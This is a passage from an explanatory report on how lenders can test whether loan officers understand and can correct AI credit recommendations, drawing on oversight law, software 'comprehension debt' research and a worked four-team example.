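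Most customers couldn't. They saw a consultant once or a few times over several years and assumed the expert knew best. Those who had doubts tried another bank, so the consultants heard few complaints and carried on. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026), which describes the same research, adds that several customers noticed the consultants' confusion when asking them follow-up questions.

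The seed sorters began in the same way. They told the managers who shipped the seed that a batch had poor colour, even when they didn't know why the machine had rejected it. But these managers kept asking why, because they had to decide which country to send each batch to. The sorters started studying the machine's images and ran small projects to see which features predicted how the seed grew. Later, the sorters met the managers every week and could point to a part of an image that might indicate late growth.

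Recruiters faced demanding questions too, but responded differently. At first they showed managers the system's personality scores, although one recruiter admitted having no idea why it had picked certain traits. Managers asked whether a score of 59 was good. The recruiters then worked with developers on an automatic report that compared each candidate with current employees and suggested interview questions. One recruiter said their dream was to let the tool speak for itself. Managers liked the report and used it, but this doesn't show that the recruiters understood the selections any better.

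Mayer and colleagues studied only three workplaces, so they can't prove that repeated questioning made the difference, and they didn't test anyone's understanding. The systems also made predictions without writing out their reasoning as a language model does. Still, the comparison suggests that a lender shouldn't take a lack of complaints as evidence of good explanations. A colleague who has seen the system's reasons could sit in on some of the officer's conversations with applicants and check whether the officer's explanations match those reasons. Harvard Business Review also advises managers to reward employees for questioning decisions that seem hard to justify.

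### People who prefer not to see the explanation

People may have reasons to avoid an explanation even when a good one is available. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked people to act as loan officers for a private US lender making real $10,000 loans. The study had 2,512 online participants, according to Rand (2026) in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*. They looked at pairs of unemployed borrowers, and in each pair the AI system put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could look at the prediction and, in many versions of the study, an explanation of it.

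*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Participants who earned a bonus if the borrower repaid were more eager to see the prediction and more likely to skip the explanation, especially if they knew the explanation might involve race or gender. In a version of the study that drew attention to fairness checks, they skipped the explanation about ten percentage points more often than participants whose pay didn't depend on repayment.

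The gap almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, so these people weren't just saving time. When explanations did reveal that the system penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants overrode it more often. Those with a bonus apparently preferred not to learn something that might make them give up money. At a lender, an officer who never opens the explanation can truthfully say she didn't know gender played a part, but that doesn't help the applicant.

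A second experiment found a more innocent reason for neglecting explanations. Participants saw a loan that the system had labelled high-risk, perhaps because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They said how much they would pay to learn whether this was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years on a full-time professional course. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap had caused the label, the label was probably wrong. But participants offered 25.6% less for it. Their offers rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan guided them through the logic. Similarly, an officer who knows that the car loan has ended has more reason to check whether the system counted it, but may feel she already knows enough.

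These participants were online, and nobody questioned them afterwards about their choices. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) mentions research in which people were less likely to follow automated advice uncritically when they were held accountable for their performance or accuracy. This is compatible with Chan's result, even though his bonus also rewarded performance. People welcome an explanation that helps them be accurate when only accuracy counts, but in Chan's experiment an explanation could also reveal that the profitable choice was unfair. A lender that pays officers by repayment should therefore not let them choose whether to look at explanations. Making them click on one wouldn't be enough, and asking them to explain a few randomly chosen refusals to a colleague would be a better check.

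### What the law requires

As adopted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act treats most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and three of its articles bear on understanding. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people should be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on such a system significantly affects them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

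None of these articles requires an organisation to test whether its staff can explain or check a decision without AI. A lender could use such a test as evidence of the competence that Article 26 requires, but it might also cite training courses and qualifications. Article 86 places the duty to explain on the organisation, so a specialist team could write the explanation even if the officer who approved the refusal understands none of it. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), who examine the legal duty to explain AI credit scores, suggest treating explanations as a public good, which would move the task even further from the individual officer.

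The European Commission has proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so a lender should check the current version of the Act to see which of these duties already apply.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to know why a lender refused them credit. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reminded lenders that the reasons must be specific and accurate when AI contributed to the refusal, as Harvard Business Review notes. The duty comes from the Act and its regulation, so it holds regardless of the reminder. It also falls on the lender and includes no test of what employees understand. US law can be stricter where lawmakers see a need, as with the yearly operating tests for reactor staff.

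A lender could meet the duty to be specific with software that prints "debt payments too high in relation to income". The duty to be accurate is harder to meet, because the notice has to give the factors the lender actually considered. If the system's stated reasons leave out something that influenced it, such as the tone of a letter, an officer who fully understands those reasons may still sign an inaccurate notice.

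## Using test results to tell the two risks apart

After a lender tests how well its officers explain recommendations and find errors in them, it has to work out what each result indicates about capability risk and accountability risk. Software developers already draw a similar distinction, because AI now writes much of the code they are accountable for.

### Cognitive debt and comprehension debt

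Developers call shortcuts that make a program harder to change later "technical debt". The developer Jason Gorman introduced the term *comprehension debt* for the time people will later need to understand code before they can safely change it. This debt grows when a team produces code faster than its members can understand it.

*Cognitive debt* has a similar meaning. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the accumulated gap between how well a person or team understands software and how well they need to understand it for present or future work. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) uses the term only for teams, while Kosmyna and colleagues used it for the weaker mental engagement of individual essay writers.

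Storey gives an example from a course she taught. By week eight, one student team could hardly change its product without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

A lender's understanding of its AI system can fall behind in the same way. Suppose that in March the vendor changes how the system counts overtime pay, and in June how it counts joint accounts, and nobody at the lender looks into either change. The recommendations still seem sensible, so the lender doesn't notice the gap until an applicant asks why her overtime didn't count.

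### Lost skill and missing understanding

In *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?*, Van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls (2026) report a 90-minute discussion among 22 people at a software conference in Germany in July 2026. The report describes skill degradation as the loss of an ability, and cognitive debt as accepting, deliberately or gradually, that one doesn't fully understand parts of a system one is responsible for. Oertel and colleagues also cite the group as distinguishing the two.

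On this view, a developer can have one problem without the other. She may read code as well as ever but have approved 5,000 lines without reading them.

The participants agreed that a human must always be accountable, but not on how. One said that nobody should ever answer "the AI did it", because checking the AI's work was their job. Another doubted that one person could answer for a huge system, and suggested that either the AI company pay for the damage or the employer hire enough staff to oversee the system. A third thought people don't lose responsibility by not knowing how a component works inside, if it is well contained and they can measure how it behaves. That is close to warranted deference, since the measurements give people grounds for relying on the component.

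The discussion shows that the distinction makes sense to people who do this work, but it can't show how often the two problems occur separately, because the researchers didn't test anyone's skill or understanding. Most participants who gave their profession were academics, and all of them came from one conference community.

Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners. They list loss of skill among the consequences for individual engineers, and loss of trust and accountability among those for teams and organisations. One source points out that reviewers can no longer assume that authors understand their own code. But some practitioners connect the two problems, because supervising an AI system takes the coding skills that people may lose by relying on it.

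In other teams, people mainly lack time to read the code, and training wouldn't give them more. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build AI agents for software work and surveyed 80 more. They use "comprehension debt" to mean understanding that teams knowingly put off because the code works. One interviewee said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, so people had started to give up reading them. Another compared the AI's code to a landmine that might explode one day, but felt he had no choice but to carry on.

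### Four lending teams

In this invented example, a lender has four teams of ten loan officers. The officers explain, without AI, why the system recommended refusing certain applicants. Each team also divides up and checks 200 files, of which 100 contain a planted error and 100 are sound. For simplicity, every team wrongly objects to 10% of the sound files.

| Team | Unaided explanation | Seeded errors found | d′ |
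|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 80% | 2.12 |
| B | 80% | 30% | 0.76 |
| C | 35% | 78% | 2.05 |
| D | 30% | 25% | 0.61 |

Among 1,000 ordinary files with 50 errors, team A would catch 40 errors, team C 39, team B 15 and team D 12 or 13. The differences between A and C and between B and D are too small to mean much. With 100 faulty files in the test, team B's true rate could plausibly be from 22% to 40% and team D's from 17% to 34%, so the lender can't tell which of the two is worse at finding errors.

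**Team A** does well on both tests. Its officers can probably catch most errors of the kinds tested, and can tell applicants why the system recommended refusing them.

**Team B** can give reasons but misses errors, which points to capability risk. If an applicant pointed out that she had repaid her car loan, a Team B officer could probably work out that the refusal was no longer justified. But few applicants know which figures the system used, so most of the errors would go uncorrected.

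**Team C** ignores the system's reasons and reassesses each application from the payslips and bank statements. Its officers would catch the car loan, but most can't tell an applicant why the system recommended refusal.

How much this matters depends on who really decides. If the officer decides by her own assessment, she can give the applicant the true reasons for the decision, so the low score is only weak evidence of accountability risk. But if the system's recommendation stands unless an officer finds an error, the applicant was refused for the system's reasons, and hardly anyone on the team knows what they were.

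**Team D** does badly on both tests, so the lender has reason to worry about both risks.

### Good scores without authority

Suppose team A's officers can add a comment to a refusal but can't overturn it. Only the head of lending can, and she usually takes six weeks. Accountability risk then remains despite the team's good scores, because the person who answers the applicant's call can explain the refusal and agree that it is wrong, but can't change it. Errors also still reach applicants, even though the officers can catch them.

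*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) proposes the opposite arrangement for bank loans. A loan officer or risk manager makes the final decision, can consider circumstances such as a recent job change, and can pause the system if it turns out to be biased.

Formal authority isn't enough if people have no time to use it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a reviewer who approved an AI agent's proposals to freeze borrowers' accounts while checking 300 proposals a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 96 seconds for each. The paper argues that the organisation is still accountable for the frozen accounts, and that the reviewer's approvals are evidence of badly designed oversight.

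Besides time and authority, the record next to the scores should show who is named, what evidence they see and whom they rely on. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) does something similar for air-traffic control, with separate entries for what controllers know, what they may override and which incidents they must prevent. Mao and colleagues add that authority requires clear decision rights, a way to escalate problems and the ability to override the system. Team A's record might look like this:

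| What to record | Entry for team A |
|---|---|
| Who is named | The officer who signs the refusal letter |
| Authority | Can comment; only the head of lending can reverse a refusal, usually after six weeks |
| Evidence and time | The whole file and the system's reasons; six minutes per file |
| Whom they rely on | The risk team for the 40% ceiling; the vendor for reading bank statements, with no test results on file |

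This record shows two problems that the scores can't. The officer who signs the letter isn't the person who can change the decision, and nobody has good grounds for relying on the vendor.

### Matching the remedy to the finding

| Finding | Possible remedy | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Officers explain well but miss errors | Practice on realistic errors, or a better automated check | Test with new seeded errors |
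| Officers catch errors but don't know the system's reasons | Access to the system's records | Repeat both tests |
| Officers do well but can't change a decision | Authority to reverse it, or another name on the letter | Time how long a correction takes |
| Officers do badly on both tests | Another team, or no AI recommendations for these loans | Test whoever takes over |

Before it trains team B, the lender should find out why the officers miss errors. It could give some of them twice as much time per file. If those officers then find most of the errors, giving them fewer files would help more than a course.

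If they still miss the errors, telling them to double-check won't help much. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) analysed 621 diary entries by 207 students on a software course. Many students knew that AI could be wrong, but some lacked the knowledge to notice when it was. Ahmad concludes that verification is a competence and not just a behaviour. The diaries are the students' own accounts of a single course, but the conclusion is plausible for lending too. An officer who doesn't know how a repaid loan appears on a bank statement can check the statement twice and still miss the loan.

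The lender can also prevent some errors at their source. If the system keeps counting repaid loans because it receives old data from a credit bureau, getting newer data would help more than asking officers to catch each case.

Team C may lack information rather than ability. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021) describes a bank that did not tell the staff who used its mortgage system in detail how it worked, to prevent them from gaming it. A lender with the same worry could show officers the reasons for a recommendation only after they have recorded their own verdict. This would also keep their checks independent, and that independence may be why team C finds so many errors. Alternatively, a specialist with access to the records could answer applicants' questions, and the refusal letter should then name that person.

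The simplest remedy for team A is to let the officers reverse a refusal themselves. If the lender doesn't want that, the head of lending should sign the letters and take the calls, or appoint someone who can change a decision within days.

The lender might stop giving team D AI recommendations, but officers who find only a quarter of the errors may not be able to assess loans on their own. Team A or team C could take over the files while team D trains. If no team can assess a certain kind of loan without the system, the lender has to decide whether to offer that loan at all.

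Some developers whom Lyu and colleagues interviewed asked the AI to fix faulty code they didn't understand, then ran automatic tests on the result. Only 54% of survey respondents rated this practice effective, the lowest figure for any of the 12 practices in the study, though these ratings are opinions, not measured results. At a lender, the AI might well correct a file this way, but the officer still couldn't give the applicant an explanation of her own.

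Another proposal is a *comprehension gate*, which lets developers submit AI-written code only once they can explain it. The short reason a loan officer writes in the file could serve as such a gate. But van Heesch and colleagues warn of "fly-by approval", in which people who must constantly confirm things start to agree without thinking, as they do with cookie banners. An officer with 30 files a day would probably soon paste the same sentence into each one, so random spot checks would work better.

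### Accountable partial understanding

No one at a lender understands the whole system, so a perfect score can't be the goal. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, asks how an organisation can answer for a system that it understands only in part. He writes about software security, where AI agents may change a firewall or prepare an update for an insulin pump. His answer has six conditions, which a lender could apply as follows:

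- **Scope and assumptions:** the lender states that it tested the system on salaried applicants, and that its results assume up-to-date credit data.
- **Evidence:** people can inspect the bank statement itself and don't have to rely on the system's summary.
- **Responsibility:** a named person accepts the evidence and responds to challenges.
- **Unknowns:** the lender records that nobody has tested the system on seasonal workers.
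- **Action:** the people who need this information can use it to correct or stop a decision.
- **Maintenance:** the lender notices when a change makes earlier evidence out of date.

Dykstra also argues that people in different roles need to understand different things. An officer needs to know what the system is doing now and how to intervene, and an auditor needs to know what supports the lender's claims. An applicant needs to know what decision affected her and how to challenge it, and an executive needs to know which unknowns the organisation is accepting. Giving everybody the same test would therefore be a mistake.

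The six conditions concern what an organisation documents, assigns and maintains, so a lender could meet most of them on paper even if its officers could not explain a single loan refusal. The two tests would reveal this problem. The conditions also cover matters the tests do not, especially authority and change over time.

Dykstra suggests measuring how long an organisation takes to notice that its understanding is out of date, which he calls *invalidation latency*. Suppose the vendor updates the system on March 1 and the lender realises on April 20 that its officers' January scores no longer apply. The latency is 50 days, during which the lender relied on results for a system it no longer had. An auditor could test this by changing a setting and waiting to see who notices. Dykstra presents all this as a framework and not a finished method, and lists how to measure accountable partial understanding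 among the open questions.

### Objections to testing staff

Explaining and finding errors may be one general ability, in which case a single test would be enough. Some results from Oertel and colleagues suggest that good programmers may be better at both. Each extra point that participants gave themselves for programming skill, on a five-point scale, was associated with about 37% less time per fault found, and each extra point for understanding their own program with about 20% less.

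Mahmoud (2026), in *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education*, proposes that students show separately that they can explain, verify, modify and account for AI-assisted work, but this teaching proposal doesn't prove that the abilities are distinct. Better evidence comes from the experiment with the wavy curves, in which some people predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern.

A lender could test the objection on its own staff. It would calculate the correlation between the two scores and correct it for the fact that short tests are unreliable:

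$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}}$$

The reliability of a test is the correlation between officers' scores on two equivalent versions of it. If the observed correlation is 0.55 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.7, the corrected correlation is about 0.85, so the tests measure nearly the same thing. If both reliabilities are 0.9, the corrected correlation is only 0.61. The lender would need to test many officers, because if the observed correlation among 40 officers is 0.55, the uncorrected correlation in a much larger group could plausibly be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.74.

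Even a high correlation wouldn't make one of the tests useless. If the lender hides the system's reasons from team C, the team's officers will explain them badly no matter how able they are.

Testing also **takes time**. If a team of ten splits the 200 files evenly and spends five minutes on each, every officer needs 100 minutes. If the explanation test takes 20 minutes and two colleagues mark it, one round takes the team about 27 working hours, not counting the time to prepare the files. A lender can't do this every month for every kind of loan. The focus group's rule for overseeing AI was to consider how uncertain a decision is and how costly it would be to change later. By that rule, a lender would test its mortgage officers more often than those who approve small overdrafts.

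Officers may **train for the test**. This helps if the seeded errors resemble real ones, because officers who learn to spot a repaid loan in a test file can also spot one in an ordinary file. It does harm if they memorise the particular test files. People who build AI agents have the same problem, and one told Lyu and colleagues that a public benchmark stops being useful within about three months because developers optimise their models for it. A lender should keep its test files private and replace them regularly.

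The most serious objection is that the lender may use the results to blame its staff. Tavantzis and colleagues recommend measuring understanding only for whole teams and keeping the scores out of performance reviews, because people who fear for their jobs will hide what they don't understand.

This advice works for capability risk, where the lender mainly needs to know how many errors get through. It works less well for accountability risk, because a particular person signs each letter. Team A's 85% could come from nine officers who score about 94% and one who scores zero and would keep signing refusals she can't explain.

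The lender could tell each officer her own result and give managers only the team's. It could then require officers to pass a separate individual test before signing letters, with time to practise and the option to retake it. An officer who hasn't passed would work with a colleague who signs. Staff may still doubt that the results will stay out of a dispute. It would help if the lender agreed in advance that nobody may cite a score without the record of how much time, evidence and authority the officer had. Otherwise the officer may be blamed for errors she had little power to prevent, a position known as a "moral crumple zone" or, in Dykstra's term, a "liability sink".

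### Checking the scores against real incidents

Nobody has yet checked these scores against incidents, so linking them to the two risks is still an inference. It seems reasonable that team B would let more errors through than team A, and that team C would have more trouble with applicants' questions. But officers may work differently when no one is testing them, and the seeded errors may not resemble the ones that occur in real cases.

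A lender could test the inference by assigning files to the teams at random. For every error that surfaced later, it would record which team had passed the file. For every complaint, it would record whether the person named on the letter could give the true reason and how long a correction took.

This would take a lot of files. Among 1,000 files with 50 errors, team A should miss 10 and team B 35. If only one in five missed errors is ever discovered, the lender would see two for team A and seven for team B. Two equally good teams would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. With 5,000 files per team, the lender would expect to see 10 and 35, a difference that chance could hardly explain.

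Complaints reveal only some of the missed errors, so experienced colleagues should also review a random sample of each team's decisions without knowing which team made them or how that team scored.
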